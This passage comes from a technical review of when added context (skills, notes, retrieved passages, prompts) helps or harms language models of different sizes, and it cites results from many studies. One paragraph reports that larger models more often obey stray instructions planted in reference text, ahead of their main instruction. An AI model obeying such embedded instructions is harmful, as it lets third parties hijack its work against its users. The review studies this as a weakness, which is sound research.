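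Dou and colleagues also classified the errors and found that models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context less. The rate of ignored context was 55.3% for GPT-5.1 and about 66% for the two weakest models. Across all ten models, this rate had a correlation of −0.85 with the solve rate. Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, with a below-average solve rate but one of the lowest rates of ignored context. Misuse of the context showed no similar improvement, with rates between 60% and 66% for every model.

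The trend may be weaker than it appears. If these rates are shares of all answers, a model that solves more tasks has fewer failed answers in which it could have ignored something. As shares of failed answers, the rates would be about 72% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Doubao 1.6, the model with the highest rate. The difference is small but still goes against the assumption.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found a much steeper trend with a more artificial task. Models tracked four letters as the letters were swapped between boxes, and wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The model counted as following the edit if the rest of its work and its answer were correct given the wrong arrangement.

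The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. Across 25 models, this rate correlated at 0.99 with how accurately they tracked the letters unaided. Much of that reflects competence, since a model that loses track of the letters can't carry an edit through correctly. But when Xin counted only problems that the model had right up to the edited step, the smallest models still followed only 39–44% of edits.

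Xin edited the model's own reasoning, not an artefact from somebody else, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The models also needed their written steps for this task, because without them they could do no better than chance once there were four or more swaps. A 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues found the opposite of Xin's result on many ordinary tasks, where larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. Xin's explanation is that a model doesn't need to rely on written steps when it can solve the problem without them.

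The same distinction reconciles these results with the smaller gains in Shaposhnikov and colleagues' study. CL-bench and Xin's experiment measure how well a receiver uses information it needs, while a usefulness gain also depends on how well the receiver could do without it. Strong models can therefore use a text at least as well as weak ones and still gain less from it. Zhao and colleagues found no trend with model size for short lessons, which had little influence on Qwen3 models of any size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

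### What non-use does to a ranking

If a receiver opens artefacts in a fraction u of its runs, whichever artefact it gets, the measured difference between A and B is u times what it would be if the receiver always opened them. At Kimi's rate of 58%, a lead that would otherwise be 6 points shrinks to 3.5. Random error does not shrink with it, so an experimenter would need about three times as many tasks to detect the lead.

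If a receiver opens some artefacts more often than others, their usefulness ranking can change. Suppose artefact A adds 12 points when opened and artefact B adds 8. A has a vague description, so the receiver opens it in only half its runs, compared with 90% for B. The measured gains are then 6 points for A and 7.2 for B, but A would rank first for a receiver that always opens both. The rankings differ because of A's description, even if both receivers would benefit equally from the contents.

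Redundant advice also shrinks the score differences behind a ranking. A receiver that already does everything A and B advise will score about the same with either, however much they differ for a receiver that needs them. Whether a receiver ignores the advice or already follows it, the remaining differences are mostly noise. If one receiver's behaviour does not depend on A or B, its ranking of them is random and will disagree with any other receiver's about half the time, however precisely the experimenter measures the other receiver.

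## When does added context make a receiver worse?

An artefact can fix some of the tasks a receiver fails and spoil some of those it would have solved. Let c be the receiver's score with nothing, r the share of its failures that the artefact fixes, and m the share of its successes that the artefact spoils. Then

gain = (1 − c) × r − c × m

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any artefact and receiver. It shows that an artefact can harm a strong receiver even if that receiver is no easier to mislead than a weak one. Suppose an artefact fixes half of each receiver's failures and spoils a tenth of its successes. A receiver that scores 50% unaided gains 20 points. One that scores 90% loses 4 points because it has far more successes to spoil than failures to fix.

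In practice, r and m also differ between receivers, and m depends heavily on what is wrong with the artefact. The artefact may be irrelevant to the task, out of date, or sound advice that displaces a better method.

### Irrelevant passages

Search systems often return passages that are on the right subject but do not answer the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and an irrelevant passage, and told it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer wasn't there. The passage's score is

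distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE)

A score near 1 means the model almost always answers, even though the passage does not support an answer. The model might still answer correctly from memory, so the score is better for comparing passages on the same question than for counting errors.

One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A test passage described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for three with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon 3 3B named the wrong film even when its prompt also included a passage with the right one.

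Amiraz and colleagues then measured accuracy on Natural Questions with a correct passage alone and with a distracting one beside it. Distracting passages that scored above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 11.1 to 11.5 points for the 3B models, 6.7 to 10.8 for the 7B and 8B models, and 5.9 for the 70B model. Each model seems to have received passages that scored above 0.8 for that particular model, which would exclude the passage about the song from the 70B model's set. The difference between sizes would probably be larger if every model had received the same passages.

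The models ranked passages very similarly by distracting effect, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. If so, a weak model could screen passages for a strong one. But most scores lie near 0 or 1, and models can easily agree on a ranking when the passages fall into two well-separated groups. Better search does not remove the problem, because the irrelevant passages near the top became more distracting when the researchers added a second model to re-sort the search results.

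*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant text to tasks from 11 benchmarks, using random documents, random chat histories, and passages that looked relevant but didn't help. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the added text generally hurt larger models less. The biggest improvement came between 4B and 8B, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

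Across model families, scoring well on tasks without distractors did little to protect a model when distractors were added. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest harmonic mean score without distractors and lost 38% of it when the researchers added relevant-looking passages. The weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lost 81%. But a single score near zero drags down a harmonic mean, and the weak model scored 0.8% on one benchmark. With ordinary averages, Gemini falls from 80.2% to 57.0% and the weak model from 48.5% to 26.8%, which is about the same loss in points.

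Some irrelevant text harms larger models more than smaller ones. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to their main instruction when the reference text contained stray instructions. With extended reasoning switched off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which hurts them when they should ignore an instruction. Switching extended reasoning on partly restored the larger models' pass rate.

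### Copying from the context

Part of the explanation may be *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to favour words because they appeared in its input, whether or not they are relevant. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a raw score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Entrainment is how much a token's score rises when the context contains it.

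In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put different kinds of context before factual questions given to seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. False statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the false answer's score by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. The effect of random words such as "Calculator" grew with model size, from an increase of 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest.

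Both trends fit a power law:

entrainment = a × Nᵇ

Entrainment scaled as N^b, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements, −0.13 for true statements on a related subject, +0.09 for true statements on an unrelated subject, and +0.22 for random words. By these estimates, a model ten times as large has about half the entrainment from false statements and 1.6 times as much from random words. The exponents had the same signs in a second model family, Pythia.

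Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from their input and at suppressing content that conflicts with what they have learned. In their account, a false claim about Germany triggers the suppression, but a stray word contains no claim to suppress, so nothing offsets the copying. They infer this from the models' outputs and did not examine the internal mechanisms.

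More entrainment does not necessarily mean more wrong answers, because larger models also start with higher scores for the right answer. False statements entrained even the 13-billion-parameter model slightly more than random words did.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences in newer models. They measured how much a context raised the average log-probability per token of a possible reply. When the reply repeated an opinion from the context word for word, the increase was 3.91 for Qwen3 0.6B and 3.35 for Qwen3 32B. For false factual statements, the increase grew slightly with model size, unlike in Kukreja and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

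The context also raised the probability of some sentences it did not contain, and this effect grew with model size. In one test, the increase was 0.06 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.27 for the 32B model. Liu and Chu think larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style and depend less on its exact words. If so, a larger receiver may repeat less of an irrelevant text but still be affected more by its topic and style.

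Even a true but irrelevant sentence can reduce accuracy. Six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 74.1% accuracy on factual questions with no context. Their average fell to 55.9% after a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, and to 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question.

Training mattered as well as size. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.4% unaided to 22.4% with false statements, while the version trained to follow instructions, which is the same size, fell from 79.2% to 55.3%, less than half as large a drop.

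### Outdated notes

An AI agent often hands part of a job to a second agent. If the second agent inherits all of the first one's notes, these may include conclusions that the first has since corrected. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, compared three policies for what the second agent receives:

- **Fresh start:** only the evidence.
- **Curated handoff:** the evidence and the current conclusion.
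- **Full inheritance:** the evidence, the current conclusion, and between 1 and 32 copies of an outdated one.

In one task, the evidence lists spending of $40 and $30 on groceries, and $50, $25 and $40 on dining. The current note lists dining as the highest category, while the outdated note lists groceries, which was correct before the later dining entries arrived. The evidence alone is always enough to find the answer, so if a receiver does worse with full inheritance than with a fresh start, missing information is not the cause.

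The receivers were Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off, and the main tasks were adding and counting. Hu and Ramachandran split the effect of full inheritance into two parts:

net effect = reuse benefit − stale penalty

The reuse benefit is the score with the curated handoff minus the score with a fresh start. The stale penalty is the score with the curated handoff minus the score with full inheritance. These are the results with 32 outdated copies, in percentage points except where marked:

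| Receiver | Fresh start | Reuse benefit | Stale penalty | Net effect | Chose the outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66% | 31 | 50 | −19 | 51% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82% | 18 | 3 | +15 | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 15 | 2 | +13 | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 20 | 0 | +20 | 0% |

Only the 1.7B model did worse than with a fresh start. Hu and Ramachandran call the range of capability in which this happens a *danger band*. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from a fresh start is −25 to −12 for the 1.7B model and +12 to +19 for the 4B model. Both effects are more than five standard errors from zero, so this sign change easily passes Gail and Simon's test. The curated handoff was the best policy for both models, but the other two policies switched order.

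The 0.6B model was not resistant to the outdated notes. With full inheritance, it solved 53% of the tasks and the 1.7B model solved 47%. The 1.7B model's unaided score was 13 points higher, which accounts for most of the 19-point difference between their net effects.

The harm also took a lot of repetition. With a single outdated copy, the 1.7B model still gained 24 points over a fresh start, and its loss became significant only at 32 copies. Real agents rarely inherit the same mistake 32 times. But in a more realistic version, where the first agent wrote its own notes, including running totals, one outdated note lowered the 1.7B model's score by 17 points. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B models showed no significant harm. A brief outdated note without the totals made little difference to any of the four models.

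In smaller tests on the 1.7B model, replacing the outdated copies with neutral text of the same length turned a loss of 15 points into a gain of 33, so length alone did not cause the loss. Moving the outdated copies from the end of the notes to the start turned the loss into a gain of 14. Switching on extended reasoning did not help.

### Is the danger band about capability?

Hu and Ramachandran varied the difficulty of the counting task over eight levels to separate the effect of a model's unaided score from that of its size. Models with the same unaided score could respond to added context in opposite ways. On tasks where each scored about 86% unaided, the 1.7B model lost 9 points and the 4B model gained 14. On tasks where each scored about 70%, the 1.7B model lost 12 points and the 8B model gained 27.

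Added context could also help a model at some difficulty levels and hurt it at others. The 0.6B model lost 13 points at the easiest level, where it scored 83% unaided, while the 1.7B model gained 23 points at the hardest level, where it scored 31% unaided.

Adding each net effect to the unaided score gives the score with the notes, which shows why. Across the six hardest levels, the 1.7B model's unaided score fell from 70% to 31%, but its score with all the notes stayed between 52% and 58%. The 4B and 8B models scored 98% or more with the notes at every level. On these tasks, the score with the notes seems to depend mainly on which note the receiver follows, and hardly at all on how well it counts. The notes help if that score is higher than the receiver's unaided score and hurt if it is lower.

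Hu and Ramachandran repeated the counting test with three Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B had no significant loss at any level. Llama 3.2 3B lost 3 points at the easiest level, and the 1B model lost up to 10 points at several levels. These results suggest that the losses stop somewhere between 3B and 8B, and that the smallest models are not exempt from them. But the 1B model's results are hard to interpret because its unaided scores of 14% to 20% are below the 25% expected from guessing.

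The threshold also depends on the task. On medium-difficulty addition tasks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 14 points (confidence interval 2 to 27). On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of ordinary questions, no Qwen3 model had a significant net loss. HotpotQA's answers are usually easy to find in the text, so there is little reason to rely on a note. On MuSiQue, the smaller models solved too few questions unaided for their scores to fall much.

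The most worrying result came from removing the current note. With only the evidence and 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, accuracy fell by 33 points for the 0.6B model, 64 for the 1.7B model, 75 for the 4B model and 78 for the 8B model. The 8B model went from solving 84% of these tasks with the evidence alone to solving 6%. So the larger models' resistance in the main experiment came from comparing two notes rather than from checking the evidence.

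In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran gave models an outdated note from memory while a reliable tool held the correct value. Larger models resisted a plain outdated note, but a note made to look recent harmed them most.

In the delegation study, Hu and Ramachandran also tried choosing a policy from unaided scores. Models that scored below 74% got a fresh start, and the others got full inheritance. Compared with full inheritance for every model, this rule gained 4.8 points on the adding and counting tasks they had tuned it on, but lost 5.4 on MuSiQue. The curated handoff beat full inheritance by 21.1 points on the adding and counting tasks, 10.4 on MuSiQue and 6.8 on HotpotQA. However, this handoff always contained the right conclusion, and a real curator would sometimes pass on the wrong one.

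### Advice that displaces a better method

Advice can be reasonable and still make a receiver worse if it replaces something that worked better. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first contained only the problem, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third, a constraining prompt, told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

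| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini, 100 problems | gpt-4o, 100 problems | gpt-5, 100 problems | gpt-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Constraining | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

The constraining prompt beat the step-by-step prompt on gpt-4o but lost to it on gpt-5, a reversal Khan calls a "Prompting Inversion". According to Khan, the constraints keep the weaker model from making mistakes but restrict the stronger one.

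The gpt-5 half of this reversal has much stronger support than the gpt-4o half. On 1,317 problems, gpt-5 made 79 errors with the first prompt and 48 with the second, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. On 100 problems, gpt-4o made 3 errors with the first prompt and 7 with the second, a difference of 1.3 standard errors. The smaller squared z-score is about 1.7, well below Gail and Simon's cutoff of 2.71.

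Comparing the prompts problem by problem would not make the difference statistically significant. At best, the constraining prompt fixed four of the step-by-step prompt's errors and introduced none. If the prompts were equally good, all four differences would still favour the constraining prompt one time in 16, which is too often for significance at the 5% level. Khan's breakdown of errors suggests a less favourable case, because two of the constraining prompt's three errors were of kinds the step-by-step prompt never produced. Running gpt-4o on the other 1,217 problems would have been a much better test.

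The constraining prompt's effect does not turn negative on gpt-5 either. The model gave 1,238 correct answers both with that prompt and with the problem alone, and more with the step-by-step prompt.

The scoring may also have favoured the constraining prompt. Khan's program first searched each reply for the words "Final Answer:", which only that prompt required, and otherwise took a boxed answer or the last number. It could therefore have marked some correct answers to the other prompts as wrong. If so, the constraining prompt's reported lead on gpt-4o is too large and its reported deficit on gpt-5 is too small.

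Khan argues that gpt-5 took the ban on common sense too literally. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another, which normally means twice as old. With the constraining prompt, gpt-5 added the two years to the first phone's age and made it three times as old. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three errors in the 100-problem sample, and some of the worked examples are faulty. In the phone example, the quoted reasoning reaches 15 years, but Khan lists the model's answer as 12. One supposed failure of step-by-step prompting on gpt-4o ends in the correct answer.

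Qwen3 8B's results on household tasks are better evidence that guidance can displace a good method, because the skills replaced short action sequences that already worked. Qwen3 8B was a mid-sized model in its family, so this kind of harm is not limited to the strongest receivers.

### Why harm need not follow capability

The harmful part of the gain is c × m, where c is the receiver's unaided score and m is the share of its unaided successes that the artefact turns into failures. A more capable receiver has a higher c by definition, but its m can be higher or lower.

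If m, the share of a receiver's successes that an artefact spoils, stays high for everyone, the strongest receivers lose most, as they did when no current note contradicted the outdated one. If m falls as capability rises, receivers of middling capability can lose most. Suppose three receivers score 20%, 60% and 90% unaided, and an artefact spoils 60%, 50% and 5% of their successes. If it fixes none of their failures, they lose 12, 30 and 4.5 points. The middle receiver is slightly harder to mislead than the weakest one but has three times as many successes to lose.

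Whether m falls depends on which ability the artefact tests. A passage about a popular misconception misleads receivers that read carelessly, and larger models tend to read better. A stray instruction does harm when the receiver is good at following instructions, a skill that also tends to improve with size. An outdated note harms a strong receiver mainly when there is no current note to compare it with, because the receiver may then not use its ability to check the evidence.

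A test on one weak and one strong receiver can therefore miss the harm. Someone who tried full inheritance only on Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B would have seen no change in the 0.6B model and a 13-point gain in the 8B model, and might have concluded that it was safe for the 1.7B model between them.

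## Does the gap between producer and receiver predict a reversal?

A receiver's capability alone does not determine whether an artefact will help it, so the producer's capability may matter too. If the gap between the two predicted which artefacts stop helping, people could choose between two skills by comparing a few benchmark scores instead of running tests. Three hypotheses about the gap lead to different predictions.

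Under the *omitted-steps hypothesis*, a strong producer leaves out steps that it takes automatically, and a weak receiver then skips them. An artefact should therefore help the receiver less, and eventually hurt its performance, as the producer gets further ahead.

The *outgrown-errors hypothesis* says that a weak producer's artefacts are full of fixes for basic errors that a strong receiver no longer makes, so they give that receiver little help or even hinder it. If this and the omitted-steps hypothesis are both true, the best producer is one near the receiver's own level, and the size of the gap matters more than its direction.

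Alternatively, the gap may matter less than how well a particular producer, receiver and task fit together. Under this *fit hypothesis*, the same two models could work well together on one task and badly on another, even with the same gap on both.

### Steps that strong models leave out

Lan and colleagues designed their study around the omitted-steps hypothesis. Besides Anthropic's spreadsheet file, they tested public skills for answering numerical questions from old US Treasury bulletins and for analysing data tables. They also repeated two of the tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. These are the gains in percentage points:

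| Task | gpt-5.4 | gpt-5.4-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5 122B | Small Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | +8.5 | −8.5 | +10.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 (4B) |
| Treasury bulletins | +4.2 | −7.1 | −8.5 | – | – |
| Data analysis | +4.0 | +4.0 | −6.0 | +1.3 | −12.0 (2B) |

The skills helped the two strong receivers, gpt-5.4 and Qwen3.5 122B, in every test, and lowered the pass rate in six of the eight tests with weak receivers. But Lan and colleagues started from skills that already worked for the strong receiver, so that receiver's gains were a condition of the experiment rather than a finding.

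The losses are also less certain than they look from the count alone. If help and harm were equally likely, at least six losses in eight would occur 14% of the time. Only the 2B model's loss is larger than two standard errors, and that model's share of correct sub-answers rose slightly with the skill, from 47.6% to 48.8%. The weaker of the two GPT models also did not consistently fare worse. gpt-4.1-mini gained on spreadsheets, where gpt-5.4-mini lost, but it lost on data analysis, where gpt-5.4-mini gained.

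The attempt to repair the skills is better evidence. If weak receivers fail because of missing steps, adding the steps should help them. In each model family, the strong model (gpt-5.4 or Qwen3.5 122B) compared its own logs with the weak receiver's, listed what the weak one had skipped, and edited the skill accordingly. All eight weak configurations achieved or tied their best pass rate with the edited skills.

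EvoSkill, an earlier method, revises a skill using only the weak receiver's failures. For gpt-5.4-mini, it did nearly as well as the edits based on missing steps, which are found by comparing the receiver's logs with the strong model's. EvoSkill scored 50.0% against 51.5% on spreadsheets and 27.1% against 30.0% on Treasury bulletins, and both methods scored 86.0% on data analysis. For the other weak receivers, the edits based on missing steps scored 1.4 to 12.0 points higher than EvoSkill. Omitted steps therefore seem to be a bigger problem for the weakest receivers, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

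The edited spreadsheet skills also helped gpt-5.4. The version for gpt-4.1-mini raised gpt-5.4's score from 67.5% to 76.5%, and the version for gpt-5.4-mini raised it further. Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model performs some of these steps inconsistently, so it also benefits from having them spelled out.

The weak models only supplied the failures, while gpt-5.4 diagnosed the problems and wrote the edits, so this shouldn't count as weak models producing good advice for a strong one. The study also has no version tuned for gpt-5.4 by the same process. Any careful revision based on practice tasks from the same benchmark might have helped gpt-5.4 as much.

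Besides adding missing steps, the edits relaxed a rule. The original file required agents always to write Excel formulas and never to paste in values calculated in Python. The version for gpt-5.4-mini allows pasted values when the user asks for them. It also includes a warning against overwriting sheets with names such as "Desired Results". If the strict formula rule made every receiver fail some tasks, relaxing it could account for part of the improvement.

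### Five producers working from the same logs

Huang and colleagues paired each of five producers with each of six receivers. The receiver attempted a set of training tasks, and the producer condensed the logs of those attempts into a skill of at most 3,000 characters. The receiver then tried new tasks with the skill in its prompt. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the tasks covered household chores, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and calls to software tools.

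The skill lowered the receiver's score in 37 of the 150 combinations, or 25%. When the producer was stronger than the receiver at the task, scores fell in 27% of cases and the average gain across all cases was 1.9 points. When the producer was weaker, the figures were 23% and 2.7 points, and when a model wrote its own skill, they were 20% and 2.4 points. These differences are small, and they don't favour strong producers.

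On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest unaided score (37.2%) but wrote the least useful skills, with an average gain of 1.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 25.0% unaided, but its skills gave the largest average gain, 5.9 points. Across all five kinds of task, the gain was 3.1 points with skills from either GPT-5.4-mini or Flash-Lite, 2.1 with skills from GPT-5.4, and 1.8 with skills from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

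For any given receiver, all five producers worked from the same logs, so the smaller producers did better because of what they wrote about those logs, not because they had made more mistakes to learn from. Flash-Lite's skill for GPT-5.4's spreadsheet work contained a warning that formulas written by a script stay uncalculated, and advice to compute the value in Python and write that instead. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points with this skill and 4.3 with its own, which contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". Flash-Lite's advice is nearly the opposite of the formula rule in Anthropic's file, which makes it more plausible that relaxing that rule helped Lan and colleagues' receivers.

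These results can't show ranking reversals, because each receiver got skills based on its own logs. Huang and colleagues gave all the receivers the same text in only one test, which used two spreadsheet skills written by GPT-5.4-mini. One skill was based on GPT-5.4's logs and raised all six receivers' scores, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The other was based on the logs of Qwen3.5 9B, the weakest receiver. It raised some receivers' scores modestly but lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.0 points.

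The 2.0-point loss is about 12 attempts out of 600, which chance could easily explain. The difference between the two skills is much clearer, since GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points with the skill from its own logs in the main experiment. The weaker model's skill may address errors that GPT-5.4 no longer makes, but it may also be a poor skill for any model. Qwen3.5 9B solved only 13.7% of the spreadsheet tasks unaided, so its logs contained few successes, and Huang and colleagues found in a separate test that logs consisting only of failures produced the worst skills.

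The software around a model can matter as much as the pairing of producer and receiver. GPT-5.4 gained those 9.0 points from GPT-5.4-mini's skill in a simple Python environment, but lost 5.5 points with a skill from the same producer when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors. Both tests used the same pair of models, so the capability gap can't explain the difference.

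### Can a model predict usefulness by reading?

If benchmark scores do not identify the better skill, having a model read the skills may not either. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same receiver and task, and asked which would lead to better performance. The model voted nine times on each of 151 pairs, and its majority vote picked the better skill in 46.4% of them, slightly worse than chance.

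When the gains from the two skills differed by at least five points, the judge picked the better skill only 15.8% of the time. This was its lowest accuracy, even though these pairs should have been the easiest to judge. It seems to have favored polished general advice over blunt warnings about specific failures.

Huang and colleagues then gave the judge three criteria: whether a skill explains why agents fail, gives specific steps and forbids particular risky actions. The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8%. This figure is probably too high, because they had derived the criteria from pairs in the same experiment. In a fairer test, they gave the criteria to the producers, whose new skills beat the old ones in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average.

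The judge's prompt described the task but did not name the receiver. If usefulness depended entirely on fit with the receiver, no criteria could have worked without that information. Some qualities of a skill therefore seem to help many receivers, even if other qualities help only a few.

### Advice from weaker models

The clearest support for outgrown errors comes from Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*. Their method keeps a growing set of notes on a model's successes and failures and uses the notes to revise its skills. It accepts a revision only if the model's score on a separate set of tasks improves. They gave skills developed with three source models to five receivers. The table shows the percentage of spreadsheet tasks solved:

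| Receiver | No skill | Qwen3.5 4B's skills | Qwen3.6 27B's skills | Gemini 3.5 Flash's skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The 4B model's skills became steadily less useful as the receivers got stronger, with changes of +6.5, +0.7, −0.2, −11.2 and −32.4 points from the weakest receiver to the strongest. A single bad file is unlikely to explain this decline, because the published scores average three separate runs of the whole process.

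Tang and colleagues found two reasons for Gemini's loss. The 4B model's skills contained workarounds for its limits, such as writing Python commands on a single line, and these kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also prescribed many small checks, so Gemini could run out of steps before it finished.

Yet the ranking of the three sets of skills hardly changed. Of the three, the 4B model's skills ranked last for all five receivers, including the 4B model itself. Four receivers did best with the 27B model's skills, while Gemini did best with its own. Having no skill rose from last place for the weakest receiver to third of four for the strongest. Someone who tested all three sets on the 4B model would have chosen the 27B model's skills, which raised Gemini's score by 12.9 points. Testing only the 4B model's skills would have been riskier, because they improved the 4B model's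 own score but left the strongest receiver worse off than having no skill.

On household tasks, Gemma benefited from the 4B model's skills despite a similar gap. Unaided, the 4B model scored 24.4% and Gemma 50.4%, a gap of 26 points. The 4B model's skills raised Gemma's score by 16.5 points, exactly as much as the 27B model's skills did. On spreadsheets, where the gap was 34 points, Gemma lost 11.2 points with the 4B model's skills. The result seems to depend on whether the weak model wrote down a general procedure or a workaround, as Tang and colleagues conclude.

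The omitted-steps hypothesis does not hold as a general rule either. The 4B model gained far more on spreadsheets from the 27B model's skills than from its own. But on questions about long documents, the 27B model's skills lowered the 4B model's score by 4.8 points. Tang and colleagues think small models lose track of detailed search instructions when the documents are long.

A strong model may do better with a weaker model's advice than with its own. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Li, Yin and colleagues tested this on scripts for short online dramas. A model rewrote episodes from outlines, another model compared each attempt with the professional script, and the first model turned the differences into a library of writing rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 each built a library from the same five stories. Opus then wrote 385 new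 episodes with no library, with its own library and with Sonnet's.

Six of the measures had a preferred direction, and Opus did significantly better on five of them with Sonnet's library than with its own. For example, characters put a key prop to use in 73% of Opus's episodes with Sonnet's library, 60% with its own and 56% with none. The exception was ending an episode in the middle of the action, which Opus did 73% of the time with its own library and 68% with Sonnet's, but this difference was not significant.

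Li, Yin and colleagues attribute this to the errors each model made during training. Sonnet made more basic mistakes, so it wrote more strict rules about them. Its library had 0.67 numerical rules per thousand characters, compared with 0.13 in Opus's, and it revised each set of rules a median of 19 times, compared with 4 for Opus. If this is right, Opus made these mistakes less often than Sonnet but still often enough for the rules to help, which is evidence against the outgrown-errors hypothesis. In Bao and colleagues' SkillMentor experiment, libraries built around weaker models also transferred to stronger ones with almost no loss.

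The evidence is narrow, however, because each model built only one library from the five stories, and libraries can vary a lot. Sonnet ended 56% of episodes mid-action with a library from five stories, 45% with one from ten and 67% with one from twenty. The confidence intervals account for differences between episodes but not between libraries.

The measures also count how often writing habits appear, and a higher count is not always better. With Sonnet's library, Opus opened 79% of episodes in the middle of a conflict, compared with 59% for the professional writers. Kimi K2.6, a third model, did significantly better with its own library on two measures and with Sonnet's on one. Li, Yin and colleagues did not test Sonnet with Opus's library, so the ranking of the two libraries might not reverse between a weak and a strong receiver.

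### Testing the gap as a predictor

The two large results tables, from Huang and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues, can be used to compare three predictors of the gain: the signed gap between producer and receiver, the size of that gap regardless of direction, and the receiver's unaided score. The correlations below compare results only within each task, so that differences between tasks do not create a false trend. For Tang and colleagues, they cover only the three source models whose skills went to every receiver.

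| Predictor | Huang and colleagues, 150 results | Tang and colleagues, 70 results | Tang and colleagues, 55 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | −0.07 | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| Size of gap | +0.01 | −0.52 | −0.39 |
| Receiver's unaided score | +0.06 | −0.33 | +0.21 |

None of the three predicts anything in Huang and colleagues' data. In Tang and colleagues' data, the signed gap appears to predict well, with stronger producers giving larger gains. But this correlation depends on the household tasks, where Gemini already scored 85.9% and had little room to improve, and on the 4B model's spreadsheet skills. It disappears when both are left out, as the last column shows.

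The size of the gap has the strongest correlation there, at −0.39, which would fit the idea that producers near the receiver's level are best. But most of that correlation comes from the spreadsheet tasks, and part of it from models using their own skills, where the gap is zero by definition. There is no such correlation in Huang and colleagues' larger table.

The receiver's unaided score fails to predict the average gain because the relationship between them varies by task. Across Huang and colleagues' six receivers, stronger receivers tended to gain more on spreadsheets (correlation +0.65) and less on web search (−0.67), and the trends nearly cancelled out over all five tasks. With only six receivers, neither correlation is statistically significant.

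The 220 results also make this evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only ten receivers and eight producers, all made by OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, and three of the five benchmarks are in both studies. One unusual model can change a correlation substantially, as the 4B model did. The gap could still have a moderate effect, but these data give no reason to choose an artefact by comparing its producer's score with the receiver's.

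A single average gap may also be too coarse. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) samples eight answers per problem from a strong model and a weaker one, and sorts the problems by which model succeeds more often. Some problems are solved only by the strong model, some by both but more reliably by the strong model, and some more often by the weaker model. Two pairs of models with the same average gap could have very different mixtures of these problems, so the same advice may not suit both pairs.

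### When the receiver trains on the artefact

Distillation studies have tested the gap between producer and receiver more directly than research on skills has. In *distillation*, researchers train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, and then test the student without that text. The results may not carry over to artefacts placed in a prompt, because training changes the student's weights.

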